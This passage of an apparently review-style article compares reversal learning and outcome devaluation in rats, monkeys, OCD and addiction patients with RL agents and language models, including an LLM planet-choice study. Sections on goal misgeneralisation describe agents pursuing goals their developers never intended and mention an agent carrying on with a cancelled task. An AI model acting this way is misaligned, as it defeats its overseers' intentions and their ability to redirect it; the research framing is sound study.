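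Neuroscientists long held that reversal learning depends on the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes above the eyes. Some early support came from a neighbouring region on the lower outer side of the frontal lobes. Iversen and Mishkin (1970), in *Perseverative interference in monkeys following selective lesions of the inferior prefrontal convexity*, removed this region in monkeys, which then had trouble with reversals for a time. Dias, Robbins and Roberts (1996), in *Dissociation in prefrontal cortex of affective and attentional shifts*, separated reversal learning from set-shifting. They trained marmosets, small South American monkeys, on pictures that combined shapes with lines. In a reversal, the marmoset had to stop choosing one shape and start choosing the other. In a shift, it had to ignore the shapes and choose by the lines. Orbitofrontal damage slowed the reversals but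 not the shifts, and damage further out on the side of the frontal lobes did the opposite, so the difference can't come from one task simply being harder.

In macaques, the effect of orbitofrontal damage on reversal learning turned out to depend on the surgical method. Surgeons had removed the tissue by suction, which also cuts nerve fibres passing through or near it. *Prefrontal mechanisms of behavioral flexibility, emotion regulation and value updating* (Rudebeck, Saunders and colleagues, 2013) reported on seven macaques injected with a toxin that kills nerve cells but spares passing fibres. The toxin destroyed about 77% of the orbitofrontal cortex on average, yet over nine reversals these monkeys switched as quickly as 12 unoperated monkeys. Three monkeys from earlier work, whose orbitofrontal cortex had been removed by suction, made many more errors. The toxin had clearly done damage,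 because the toxin and suction groups did equally badly when they had to avoid objects linked to a food they had just eaten their fill of.

Rudebeck and colleagues then used suction on three macaques to remove only a 3 mm wide strip at the back of the orbitofrontal cortex, where many fibres pass. These monkeys did about as badly as those that had lost the whole region, although they had practised the task before the operation. Eldridge, Mohanty and colleagues (2024), in *Aspiration removal of orbitofrontal cortex disrupts cholinergic fibers of passage*, later identified some of the fibres that suction damages. They operated on one side of the brain in three macaques and compared the two sides. On the operated side, the front of the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, had lost some of the fibres that supply it with the chemical messenger acetylcholine.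 They didn't test the monkeys' behaviour, so the loss of other fibres may cause the errors.

Marmosets don't fit this account, because Dias and colleagues had also used a fibre-sparing toxin and still found slower reversals. Rudebeck and colleagues point out that the impairment in marmosets and rodents often disappears after the first few reversals, while in macaques with suction damage it appears only around the third or fourth reversal and then lasts. They suspect that species solve the task in different ways. Studies of patients can't easily settle the question for humans because, as the review *Dopaminergic control of cognitive flexibility in humans and animals* notes, human brain damage generally affects both cells and passing fibres.

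An animal that fails after a reversal may not be perseverating. In *Separable learning systems in the macaque brain*, Walton, Behrens and colleagues had macaques choose among three options whose rewards kept changing. After orbitofrontal damage, the monkeys had trouble finding the best option following a reversal because they switched too much among all three. Castañé, Theobald and Robbins (2010), in *Selective lesions of the dorsomedial striatum impair serial spatial reversal learning*, did find perseveration in six rats with damage to the dorsomedial striatum, a deeper region in the basal ganglia. These rats made more errors than healthy rats by pressing the lever that was no longer rewarded. But when neither lever was rewarded, they stopped pressing as healthy rats did, so they could stop a useless action but had trouble switching from it to a better one.

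### What serotonin does

Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), the first-choice drugs for OCD, act on the chemical messenger serotonin, which animal experiments have linked to reversal learning. In marmosets, destroying the serotonin supply to the orbitofrontal cortex has consistently impaired reversals, but destroying the supply to the caudate nucleus, another part of the basal ganglia, has not. Loss of a different messenger, dopamine, from the caudate does impair reversals, according to *A dimensional approach to modeling symptoms of neuropsychiatric disorders*.

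The effect also depends on where the serotonin is missing. Rats that lost it only in the orbitofrontal cortex learned a first choice normally and had trouble only with the reversal. Rats that lost it throughout the brain were already slow to learn the first choice, and they did not make significantly more errors from sticking with the old option. *Serotonergic Innervations of the Orbitofrontal and Medial-prefrontal Cortices* concludes that a brain-wide shortage affects learning from rewards in general.

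Researchers can lower people's serotonin for a few hours with a drink that lacks tryptophan, which the body uses to make serotonin. Most early studies of this kind found no effect on reversals. Kanen, Apergis-Schoute and colleagues (2021), in *Serotonin depletion impairs both Pavlovian and instrumental reversal learning in healthy humans*, suspected that the feedback in those studies was too dull, often just the word "correct" or "wrong", and used a slot-machine sound and a buzzer instead. Among 69 healthy volunteers, those given the tryptophan-free drink had more trouble with reversals, and the more their tryptophan fell, the more trouble they had. The main measure was how many trials a person took to get four right in a row. Any kind of error raises that number, so it does not by itself show perseveration.

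### Patients who stay too long and patients who switch too soon

A person with OCD who rewashes clean hands seems to have missed a reversal. Experiments support this account under some conditions and contradict it under others. In *Perseveration and Shifting in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder as a Function of Uncertainty* (2023), Apergis-Schoute, van der Flier and colleagues gave two tasks to 49 patients, 21 of them unmedicated, and 43 healthy people.

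In one of the tasks the feedback was always accurate. A coloured frame indicated which hand to use and a dot indicated which finger, but people had to learn by trial and error which colour went with which hand. After 20 trials the colours swapped hands, then swapped back, then swapped again. When mistakes cost money, the unmedicated patients used the wrong hand more often than healthy people did, but only after the first and third swaps. They did as well as healthy people after the second swap, which restored the original rule. So these patients could change their responses, but they had trouble staying away from the rule they had learned first. They had no such trouble under reward or neutral feedback.

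The medicated patients, nearly all of whom took an SSRI, performed normally even under punishment. This suggests that the drugs help, although patients were not randomly assigned to them. Apergis-Schoute and colleagues also link perseveration to the severity of the illness, but the evidence is weaker because the link was statistically significant only among the medicated patients, who did not perseverate more than healthy people.

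In the other task, one of two colours was right 80% of the time, so the feedback was sometimes misleading. After 40 trials the odds swapped. Here patients had the opposite problem. After the swap, both groups were more likely than healthy people to abandon the better colour after a misleading "incorrect", and less likely to stay with a colour that had just been right.

Benzina, N'Diaye and colleagues (2021), in *A cross-species assessment of behavioral flexibility in compulsive disorders*, ran a similar task with 40 patients and 40 healthy people, and with 26 normal mice and 26 mice that groom excessively because they lack a gene. In the human version, either one correct answer in five drew negative feedback or one wrong answer in five drew positive feedback. Patients took an average of 29 trials to master a reversal, and healthy people took 26. The statistical comparison neither established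 nor ruled out a difference between the two groups, and the same was true of the mice.

The 21 patients whose main symptom was checking did differ from the others. They took about 32 trials, compared with 26 for the other patients, but they didn't choose the old option more often after a reversal. Their problem was that they changed their answer more often after positive feedback, 6.5% of the time compared with about 4% for everyone else. Twelve of the mutant mice were also slow to master reversals, and they too switched more and made fewer perseverative errors than normal mice. Both human studies found excessive switching when feedback was unreliable. Apergis-Schoute and colleagues observed perseveration only when the rule was clear, mistakes were punished and patients were not taking medication.

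Addiction fits the popular idea of perseveration somewhat better. *Compulsivity Across the Pathological Misuse of Drug and Non-Drug Rewards* (Banca, Harrison and Voon, 2016) tested 32 people with alcohol dependence who had stopped drinking at least two weeks earlier. They learned the reversal more slowly than healthy people and were more likely to repeat a choice that had just lost them money.

### How a loss changes a value, and a value changes a choice

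Someone can fail to leave a losing option because they learn too little from losses, because they always act on small differences in value, or because they tend to repeat whatever they did last. Researchers separate these causes with a mathematical model of learning and choice. In the model, the learner keeps a value Q for each option and updates the one it has just chosen:

Q ← Q + η · (r − Q)

Here r is the result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The difference r − Q measures how far the result was from what the learner expected, and the learning rate η, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that difference the learner adds to Q. Wins and losses have separate rates, η₊ and η₋. If an option has a value of 0.8 and loses once, a loss rate of 0.5 lowers its value to −0.1, while a loss rate of 0.05 lowers it only to 0.71.

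A second equation, the softmax rule, turns values into choices. With an added term for repetition, the probability of choosing option A over option B is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[β · (Q_A − Q_B) + φ · L]))

where L is +1 if the learner chose A last time and −1 if it chose B. A large β makes the learner take the higher-valued option almost every time, and a β near zero makes it choose almost at random. The last term, φ, is called *stickiness*, and it raises the chance of a repeat whatever the values are. When both options have the same value and φ is 2, the learner repeats its last choice 88% of the time.

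*5-HT 2A and 5-HT 2C receptor antagonism differentially modulate reinforcement learning* distinguishes stickiness from perseveration. Perseveration is usually measured by counting choices of the old option after a reversal, while stickiness is the tendency to repeat choices throughout the task. When Apergis-Schoute and colleagues fitted a model that included stickiness to their task with misleading feedback, both groups of patients had lower stickiness than healthy people, and the learned values of the options had less influence on their choices. The patients therefore chose more haphazardly, which is hard to reconcile with a general inability to let go.

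### Three language models choosing between two planets

In April 2026, Wang, Ward and Zhang published *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, which reports results for DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, all since replaced by newer models. They asked each model to imagine itself as a space explorer choosing between planets E and V, where each visit would win or lose 100 gold coins, and told it that the better planet might change several times. Before each choice, the model saw all its earlier choices and their results, and it had to answer with only E or V.

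At any time, either one planet gave a win on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, or both did on 50%. The odds changed once seven of the last ten choices had gone to the planet that counted as correct, or after 16 trials at the latest. The three sets of odds came in a constant order on the fixed schedule and in a random order on the random schedule. Each model completed 200 runs of 250 trials on each schedule. The human figures come from an earlier experiment.

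| | Rate of switching after a loss | Trials spent on the old planet after a change | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.04 / 0.04 | 20 / 27 | 84 / 118 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.24 / 0.21 | 7 / 10 | 126 / 136 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.24 / 0.21 | 7 / 11 | 120 / 131 |
| People | 0.50 | 3 | 137 |

(Where there are two figures, the fixed schedule comes before the random one.)

Staying after a loss is often sensible, since even the better planet produces a loss on one visit in five. But DeepSeek stayed after about 96% of its losses and more than 93% of its wins, so the result of a visit made almost no difference to its next choice.

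Total wins hardly show the problem. On the random schedule, Gemini won 136 times, almost the same as people, although it switched after a loss less than half as often as they did. Guessing would win about 125 of the 250 trials. Good players can't get far above that, because the odds change soon after they find the better planet, but a player who stays on the worse planet has to wait the full 16 trials for a change. DeepSeek won 84 times on the fixed schedule, far fewer than it would have won by guessing.

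All three models stayed longer with the old planet on the random schedule, yet they also won more often. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models respond to unpredictability by committing more firmly to a choice. Part of the increase may come from how the researchers count trials. They count from each change to uneven odds until the model stops choosing the planet that was better the last time the odds were uneven. In about a quarter of these changes on the random schedule, the same planet becomes better again after a period of equal odds, so staying with it is correct. The count can also continue past the next change. No set of odds lasted more than 16 trials, so DeepSeek's averages of 20 and 27 must include later periods, and in some of those the old planet was the better one again.

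Wang and colleagues also fitted the value-update and softmax rules to the choices, without a term for stickiness. The effect of the loss rates is easiest to see in an example. Suppose the old option has a value of 0.8, its rival has a value of 0, and the old option now loses every time. After n losses its value is

Qₙ = −1 + 1.8 · (1 − η₋)ⁿ

and it falls below the rival when (1 − η₋)ⁿ drops below 1/1.8, or about 0.56. The table gives the fitted rates from the fixed schedule and the number of losses that this takes.

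| | η₊ | η₋ | β | Straight losses needed | Average value of an option that wins 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.42 | 0.026 | 3.3 | 23 | +0.60 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.20 | 0.117 | 5.9 | 5 | −0.40 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.25 | 0.26 | 7.4 | 2 | −0.61 |
| People | 0.94 | 0.755 | 1.3 | 1 | −0.53 |

Twenty-three losses in a row almost never happen on a planet that still wins one visit in five, and each win restores some of the lost value. If a learner keeps visiting such a planet, its value settles around an average of

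(0.2 · η₊ − 0.8 · η₋) / (0.2 · η₊ + 0.8 · η₋)

which is the last column of the table. The true average result of a visit is −0.6. With DeepSeek's rates, occasional wins outweigh four times as many losses, and the planet keeps a value of about +0.60. A learner like this could stay on a bad planet indefinitely without ever judging it worse than a rival at 0.

In the fitted model, Gemini's rigidity comes from its high β, not from a low loss rate like DeepSeek's, which is a tenth as large. When the old option's value is 0.8 higher than its rival's, a learner with Gemini's β tries the rival about once in 380 choices, while one with the human β tries it about once in four. People leave the old planet quickly partly because they learn a lot from a loss and partly because they choose less consistently.

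Wang and colleagues warn against treating these numbers as psychological facts about the models. A high learning rate, for example, may reflect something the equations leave out, such as an inference that the odds have changed. Their own results support this caution, because the fitted rates changed with both the schedule and the equations. DeepSeek's learning rate for wins was 0.42 on the fixed schedule and 0.14 on the random one. Gemini's learning rate for losses on the fixed schedule fell from 0.26 to 0.14 in a second version of the fit, in which each result also pushed the value of the unchosen planet in the opposite direction. Quite different parameters can still describe nearly the same behaviour. In the example above, Gemini would need only three losses instead of two under the second fit, because the rival gains value while the old option loses it.

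The missing stickiness term matters most for DeepSeek. If a model repeats its last letter after both wins and losses, equations that can explain repetition only through values will give it a very low loss rate, even though it may just be copying. Gumaan's small models tended to repeat a call whose text was already in the context, and here the context was a long list of earlier choices, many of them the same letter. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such a bias could explain their results. Fitting φ along with the other parameters would be an easy way to check.

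Requiring a one-letter answer may also have made the models look more rigid than they are. In Hao and colleagues' card-sorting experiments, three models failed when they had to answer at once but did about as well as people when they could reason first. Wang and colleagues propose asking a model to explain what each loss implies, or to assess the planet it didn't choose, but they tested neither.

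When feedback was unreliable, the models switched choices too little, the opposite of patients with OCD, who switched too readily. The models look more like Banca and colleagues' alcohol-dependent subjects, who tended to stick with a choice after losses, but no experiment has shown that the models and these subjects do so for the same reason.

### Learning in context and learning in weights

Wang and colleagues' models, like Ye's agents, had fixed weights during a run, so they could learn about the planets only from the list of past results. The fitted learning rate therefore describes how strongly the entries in that list affected the next letter the model chose. The learning curves changed little when the letters were replaced with others or the planets were named in a different order, so a preference for one letter acquired in training is unlikely to explain the rigidity.

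Reinforcement learning does change the weights, so the value-update rule describes it much more literally. Many such systems train a network to predict how much reward an action will bring, and each prediction error shifts the weights a little. The network can therefore remain biased toward old experience from one run to the next. Researchers have described two ways it can then fail to adapt.

One is *primacy bias*, a term that Evgenii Nikishin and colleagues introduced in 2022. Many agents store past experiences and train on them repeatedly. Early on, the store holds few experiences, so the network trains on each one many times and can fit them so closely that later evidence hardly changes it. The fault lies in the network, because a fresh network can learn well from the experiences that the biased agent collected. To correct the bias, Nikishin and colleagues periodically reset part of the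 network while keeping the store. Performance drops after each reset, then recovers as the network relearns from a fuller set of experiences.

Agents trained repeatedly on early data somewhat resemble the unmedicated patients who had trouble leaving the first rule they learned, but the patients had this trouble only under punishment. Repeated training on early data does not explain why punishment should matter, and partially resetting an agent has no clinical counterpart.

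The other failure is *loss of plasticity*, in which a network trained on a long series of changing tasks becomes worse at learning anything new. Some of its units may output zero for every input, which leaves training with no signal to reactivate them. Some weights may also grow so large that an ordinary update barely changes the output. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues showed in 2024 that a network can keep learning if training continually resets a small number of its least useful units.

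After a reversal, a network that has lost plasticity may keep choosing the old option, just as a network with a bias toward that option would. Training on a new task with no old answer distinguishes the two. The network that has lost plasticity will learn the new task slowly too, much as the rats without serotonin anywhere in the brain were already slow to learn their first choice. A network whose only fault is a bias toward the old option should learn the new task at a normal speed.

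An agent with fixed weights cannot develop either failure while it is in use, but it may still have the effects of one that occurred during training. Clearing the context would not remove those effects, so developers would have to retrain the model or reset part of it.

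## Working for something no longer wanted: habit, compulsion and outcome devaluation

A reversal changes which action is rewarded, whereas in *outcome devaluation* the action keeps its result but the experimenter makes that result worthless to the subject. The experimenter then tests whether the subject still works for it. A subject that stops was under *goal-directed control*, meaning it chose the action based on the result it expected and that result's current value. A subject that carries on may have a *habit*, a response triggered by a situation regardless of the result's current value.

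Many researchers think compulsions in OCD and addiction are habits in this sense. Their critics think patients are mostly still pursuing something they want. An AI agent that carries on with a cancelled task could also be acting out of habit or still pursuing a goal. It can be harder to tell which in the agent's case, because training may have given it goals that its developers don't know about.

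### The devaluation test in rats

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed the standard test around 1980. A hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then makes the pellets less appealing while the rat is away from the lever, either by letting it eat its fill of them or by making it feel sick after eating them. Finally, the rat returns to the lever, which no longer delivers anything.

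The experimenter withholds the pellets because a rat pressing out of habit could otherwise taste one and learn on the spot that pressing now brings something unpleasant. It would soon press less, much like a rat that had known this in advance. Without pellets, a rat will press less from the start only if it already knows that pressing brings pellets and takes into account that it no longer wants them. Rats also gradually stop pressing any lever that delivers nothing, so experimenters compare pressing that used to bring the spoiled food with pressing that used to bring food the rats still like.

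After moderate training, rats work less for the spoiled food, but after extensive training they keep pressing, as de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) recount in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*. In an early demonstration from 1982, Adams found that rats cut back after 100 rewarded presses but not after 500. According to *Predictive representations* (2024), behaviour also tends to stay goal-directed when the task is complex and to become habitual when the prefrontal cortex is disrupted.

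### Stored values and computed values

The usual explanation contrasts two ways of valuing an action. A *model-free* learner stores one number for each action and adjusts it after each result, by the value-update rule that also describes reversal learning. A *model-based* learner stores what each action leads to, keeps the worth of each outcome separately, and combines the two when it has to choose:

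Q(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) · V(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability that action a brings outcome o, and V(o) is what that outcome is worth now.

Suppose one lever delivers food on 90% of presses, another delivers a drink on 50%, and food and drink are each worth 1. After enough practice, both learners value the food lever at 0.9 and the drink lever at 0.5, so both press for food. The experimenter then makes food worthless, away from the levers. The model-based learner now calculates 0.9 × 0 = 0 for the food lever and still gets 0.5 for the drink lever, so it switches at once. The model-free learner keeps pressing for food because its stored value for that lever is still 0.9, and that value changes only when it presses the lever and sees the result.

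If the lever still delivered food on every press, but the food was now nauseating, with a value of −1, the model-free learner would soon stop preferring it. With the same numbers as before and a learning rate of 0.1, its stored value would fall from 0.9 to 0.71, then 0.54, then 0.39, and after three presses it would prefer the drink lever. In a long test, it would be hard to distinguish from the model-based learner. If presses deliver nothing, the value takes six presses to fall below 0.5, and it falls just as fast for food that is still good.

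*Predictive representations* describes an influential proposal that places the model-based system in the prefrontal cortex and the model-free system in the dorsolateral striatum, part of the basal ganglia. In 2004, Henry Yin and colleagues found evidence for the striatal part of this proposal. After long training, rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum still pressed less for food once it had been devalued, while other rats did not.

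However, a learner can pass the test without planning each step. It could store a long-run forecast, such as "this lever ends in food 90% of the time", and multiply it by the current value of food. It would then stop pressing as soon as food lost its value. But suppose the lever opens a door with food behind it, and the learner sees the experimenter take the food away. A full planner would stop pressing, while this learner would keep its old forecast, and so keep pressing, until it had gone through the whole sequence again.

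Researchers also dispute whether habits are stored reward values. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) points to more recent accounts in which a habit gains strength from repetition, so an action can become habitual whatever reward it brought.

### Devaluation tests in people with OCD

In 2011 Claire Gillan and colleagues gave people with OCD a human version of the test, called the slips-of-action task. People learned by trial and error whether to press left or right for each of several pictures, and each correct press earned a particular outcome worth points. The researchers then told them that some outcomes no longer earned points. The pictures reappeared in quick succession, without feedback, and people had to press only for the outcomes that still did.

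The patients had learned the correct responses as well as healthy people, but they pressed more often for worthless outcomes. Gillan and Trevor Robbins report in *Goal-directed learning and obsessive–compulsive disorder* that the patients also knew less about which outcome each response earned, although they still knew which response went with which picture.

Patients may make the extra presses because their habits are too strong, or because their goal-directed control is weak, meaning that they predict and weigh outcomes poorly and ordinary habits take over. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, set out how the predictions of these two accounts differ. If habits are too strong, patients should know well what each response earns and fail the test only after long training. If goal-directed control is weak, they should have poor knowledge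 of what each response earns and fail after short training too. Patients' knowledge was poor in the slips-of-action task, which favours the weak-control account.

A 2014 experiment by Gillan and colleagues supports the other account. 25 patients and 25 healthy people learned to press a pedal when a signal warned of an electric shock to one wrist or the other. After three trials with each signal, the researchers disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, and both groups were equally good at not pressing that wrist's pedal. After another 30 trials with each signal, the patients pressed the useless pedal more often than the healthy people did, although they knew the signals equally well and were no more likely to expect a shock. Patients also did worse in a later brain-imaging study with 40 trials per signal. The researchers linked their failures to abnormal activity in the caudate nucleus, which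 they took as a sign of faulty goal-directed learning.

Other brain imaging is compatible with both accounts. *Mapping Compulsivity in the DSM-5 Obsessive Compulsive and Related Disorders* (Fineberg, Apergis-Schoute and colleagues, 2017) reports that when researchers provoked patients' symptoms, activity fell in regions associated with goal-directed control and rose in regions associated with habit. But *Motivation and value influences in the relative balance* cites studies of implicit learning that suggest the opposite, in which patients seemed to rely too much on goal-directed brain systems.

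In a second kind of test, the outcome keeps its value but no longer depends on the action. *Opening new vistas on obsessive-compulsive disorder with the observing response task* describes a study in which patients had trouble adjusting to this change, although they said they knew their actions now had less effect. Their trouble resembles habit but may reflect some other difficulty, because Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, found that this kind of test does not detect habits in healthy people.

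Gillan and colleagues published a much larger study in 2016, in which 1,413 people completed an online choice task and answered questionnaires about nine kinds of psychiatric symptom. In the task, symbol A usually led to room X and occasionally to room Y, while symbol B usually led to Y and occasionally to X. In each room, people made a second choice that could win them money. If someone chose A, ended up in Y by chance, and won, a model-free learner would choose A again because A came before the win, whereas a model-based learner would choose B because B leads to Y more often.

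People with more compulsive behaviour and intrusive thoughts made less use of the model-based strategy. *Neural mechanisms underlying cognitive inflexibility in obsessive-compulsive disorder* reports that this link was more specific to these symptoms than to anxiety and depression or to social withdrawal. It appeared across diagnoses, so it may reflect compulsivity in general more than OCD, but the effect was small.

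The study also did not measure habit directly. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* compared people's strategies in this sort of task with their behaviour after a devaluation. In an exploratory analysis, people who relied more on model-free learning were more goal-directed after the devaluation, the reverse of what the standard theory predicts. Model-based learning was unrelated to how goal-directed they were. A weak model-based strategy may therefore be a real feature of compulsive people without being the reason they repeat actions.

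It is also unclear whether a laboratory habit resembles a compulsion. In most psychological theories of OCD, people wash or check to avoid some harm. *Beliefs, compulsive behavior and reduced confidence in control* explains that in the habit theory, by contrast, the urge to act comes first and the obsessive thought is a later attempt to make sense of it. Gillan and colleagues argue for this view in *A trans-diagnostic perspective on obsessive-compulsive disorder*. But devaluing points or disconnecting an electrode in an experiment does not change how much a patient values clean hands. A patient could form habits unusually fast in the laboratory and still wash at home because being clean matters a great deal to them.

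### Trying to train habits into healthy people

If long practice turns people's actions into habits, as it does in rats, overtraining healthy people should produce habits. De Wit and colleagues tried this five times between 2011 and 2016.

| What people worked for | People | Shorter and longer training | How the researchers devalued it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a shock | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | Disconnected one wrist |
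| Avoiding a loud noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | Removed one earpiece |
| Coins worth points | 43 | 32 and 160 trials per picture | Made some coins cost points |
| Sweets and corn chips | 64 | 16 or 96 minutes | Let people eat their fill of one |
| Sweets and popcorn | 51 | 1 or 6 sessions | Let people eat their fill of one |

Longer training did not make people clearly less sensitive to devaluation in any of the five experiments. In the shock experiment, people reduced their responses by 74% for the disconnected wrist and by 2% for the other. In the first snack experiment, those who trained for three days pressed about 8,600 times on average, compared with 1,900 for those who trained for one day, and they adjusted to the devaluation just as well. The two snack experiments were attempts to repeat a 2009 study by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues, at the time the only study to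 report that overtraining produced habits in people.

De Wit and colleagues conclude that when compulsive patients fail such tests, weak goal-directed control is a more likely cause than strong habits. If 8,600 presses do not produce a habit in a healthy person, 30 trials with a pedal probably don't either. However, this reasoning holds only if patients form habits about as slowly as everyone else, and on the excess-habit account they form them faster. Three days of training is also very little compared with years of checking locks.

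Later researchers did induce habits. The phone-app experiment in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* produced more habitual behaviour after longer training, although people who used the app most keenly tended to stay goal-directed. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* describes a task that makes people respond inflexibly within about an hour. Its designers had to exclude 30% to 50% of participants and have not yet compared the results with other habit tests. Healthy people probably form habits in the laboratory but can usually override them when they have time and attention to spare.

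There is a different problem with the people who do seem habitual. In two large follow-ups to Tricomi's study, most participants kept pressing for a snack after eating their fill of it, even when they had trained only briefly. The researchers inferred that the task creates habits very quickly. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack. They did not have to eat it straight away, so they could have been pressing to save it for later, to do well in the experiment or to relieve boredom.

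To test this, the researchers replaced the snacks with money. Students earned diamonds and gold bars of equal value, then learned that collecting one of the two (gold for some students, diamonds for others) would now cost them money. Of 107 students, 71 clearly cut back on the outcome that now cost money. The other 36 changed less. They made up 24 of the 55 students who had trained briefly but only 12 of the 52 who had trained for longer, the opposite of what a growing habit would produce. These 36 also rated the devalued outcome as more pleasant than the other students did, and some of them had apparently misunderstood the announcement.

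Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed data from the two snack studies. People whose liking for the snack had fallen less also tended to change their pressing less. These correlations were weak (0.20 and 0.28, and 0.32 in the money experiment), so failed devaluation may explain only some of the apparent habits. But the pattern shows that persistence after a devaluation counts as habit only if the outcome has lost its value for that person.

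### Does addiction need habits?

According to the habit account of addiction, people first take a drug because they enjoy it and later because places, people and objects associated with it trigger the behaviour. Some evidence supports this. De Wit and colleagues cite studies in which people with addictions were less sensitive to devaluation, including in the slips-of-action task. In another study they cite, people with alcohol dependence showed reduced activity in a brain region involved in goal-directed control during such a test.

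The psychologist Lee Hogarth argued in 2020 that addiction mostly reflects excessive goal-directed choice, meaning that people keep taking a drug because they value it very highly, above all when they feel bad. In experiments by Hogarth and colleagues, smokers learned one response for cigarettes and another for chocolate. After the researchers devalued cigarettes, for example by letting people smoke as much as they wanted, smokers chose them less often in a test that delivered neither reward, so they were acting on what a cigarette was currently worth to them. More dependent smokers chose cigarettes more often overall but were no less sensitive to the devaluation. Hogarth also points to experiments in which a bad mood made people choose drugs more, particularly people who used drugs to cope with bad moods.

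The slips-of-action results don't refute this, because people in that task work for points. Someone could form habits easily when working for points and still take cocaine because they want it. But experiments in which people press buttons for cigarettes for a few minutes may miss habits that took years to form around a particular bar or time of day. Solly, Albertella and colleagues (2025), in *Recent advances in understanding how compulsivity is related to behavioural addictions*, allow that habit, craving and the avoidance of harm or anxiety may drive compulsive behaviour, alone or together.

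These explanations call for different treatments. Someone who drinks out of habit may benefit from avoiding the cues or practising another response to them. This will help less if they drink to relieve misery, because they can find another way to get a drink. Treating the misery makes more sense in that case.

### Why a trained policy ignores devaluation

A *policy* is the rule by which an agent picks its actions. In model-free reinforcement learning, the policy is a network that takes in the present situation and gives a value or a probability for each action, written

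π(a | s; θ)

where s is the situation, a is the action and θ stands for the weights. Rewards shaped θ during training, but they are not among the inputs. If a developer sets the reward for reaching food to zero after training and changes nothing else, then s and θ are the same as before and so are the agent's choices.

According to the standard theory of habit, a model-free policy performs the same computation that drives a rat's habitual lever pressing. Both the policy and the rat's habit system store a summary of past reward, but they don't separately record which outcome produced the reward or what that outcome is worth now. On this theory, a model-free policy passes the first test of a real analogue. If habits grow from repetition instead of reward, it no longer clearly passes.

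A purely model-free agent matches a rat less well on the second test, which is whether the same alteration has the same effect on both. A rat becomes insensitive to devaluation only after long training, and damage to the dorsolateral striatum prevents this. The agent is insensitive after any amount of training, and if a developer disabled its stored values, it would have no goal-directed system to fall back on. It resembles one part of a rat's brain more than the whole animal. An agent that also predicted the outcomes of its actions and looked up their current rewards would be a better match, because its two systems could compete.

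### Agents that learned a different goal

Training can also lead to *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent acts competently in situations unlike those it trained on but pursues a goal its developers never intended. Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed this in 2022 with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs through a level to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes two similar cases. One agent had always found cheese in the upper right corner of a maze during training, and it still went there when the cheese was elsewhere. Another had trained with twice as many chests as keys, and it collected every key even when there were only enough chests for half of them.

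These agents are not perseverating in the way an overtrained rat does. Going right and going to the coin earned the same reward throughout training, so nothing favoured the coin. The coin never controlled the agent's behaviour, so if a researcher made it worthless, the agent would still run to the end of the level. The researcher might then wrongly conclude that the agent had a strong habit of collecting coins. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found a similar mistake in human experiments, where people who seemed to be acting out of habit may have been working for an outcome that the researchers had not devalued.

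Researchers can check whether an agent is pursuing a different goal or simply failing. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) scores agents on both the intended goal and the suspected substitute, though training never uses the substitute score. An agent that does badly on the intended goal but well on the substitute is competent but pursuing a different goal. This works only when researchers can guess the substitute. In the keys and chests task, the researchers found the substitute goal hard to define, so they counted the keys the agent was carrying. These levels had at most three reachable chests, so an agent with more than three keys was collecting too many.

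*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports a more direct experiment on old goals. Brown and Young trained agents to find an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze, such as a red cross. Reaching it earned 1 point, and each step that didn't reach it lost 0.1. They then trained copies of these agents for another 3 million steps with a different object as the goal. This gave 96 agents that had been trained on two goals and 12 that had been trained on only one. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first.

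The agents still favoured features of the first goal, even when the second goal lacked them. When the two goals shared a feature, such as the colour red, training strengthened the agents' preference for it, and they learned less about the second goal's new features. So what an agent pursues can depend on its earlier training as well as its latest.

This result is less like a failed devaluation than it seems, because the first object was absent from the second stage of these two-stage experiments. No agent ever reached it and went unrewarded, so training gave the agents no reason to stop approaching it. A proper devaluation experiment would add a stage in which reaching the old object earned the agents nothing or lost them points, then test whether they still approached it in mazes where they had once been rewarded for doing so.

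### How a language model can register a devaluation

Because a language model's weights stay fixed in use, it can receive information that an outcome has been devalued only through its context, as an instruction, a tool result or an entry in its own notes. Without that information, continuing is no more a fault than a rat's pressing a lever before the food pellets have been devalued. Once the context includes it, the model can in principle change its next action, as a model-based learner would.

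Whether it does so depends on how strongly that text influences it compared with the rest of the context and tendencies from training. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a small example of such a tendency. An agent had to cross a grid to reach a goal. When a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key and got through. When the key had no use and two routes were equally short, it tended to choose the route with the key on it. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games. Because the routes were equally short, the experiment doesn't show that the agent would take a longer route to get a useless key.

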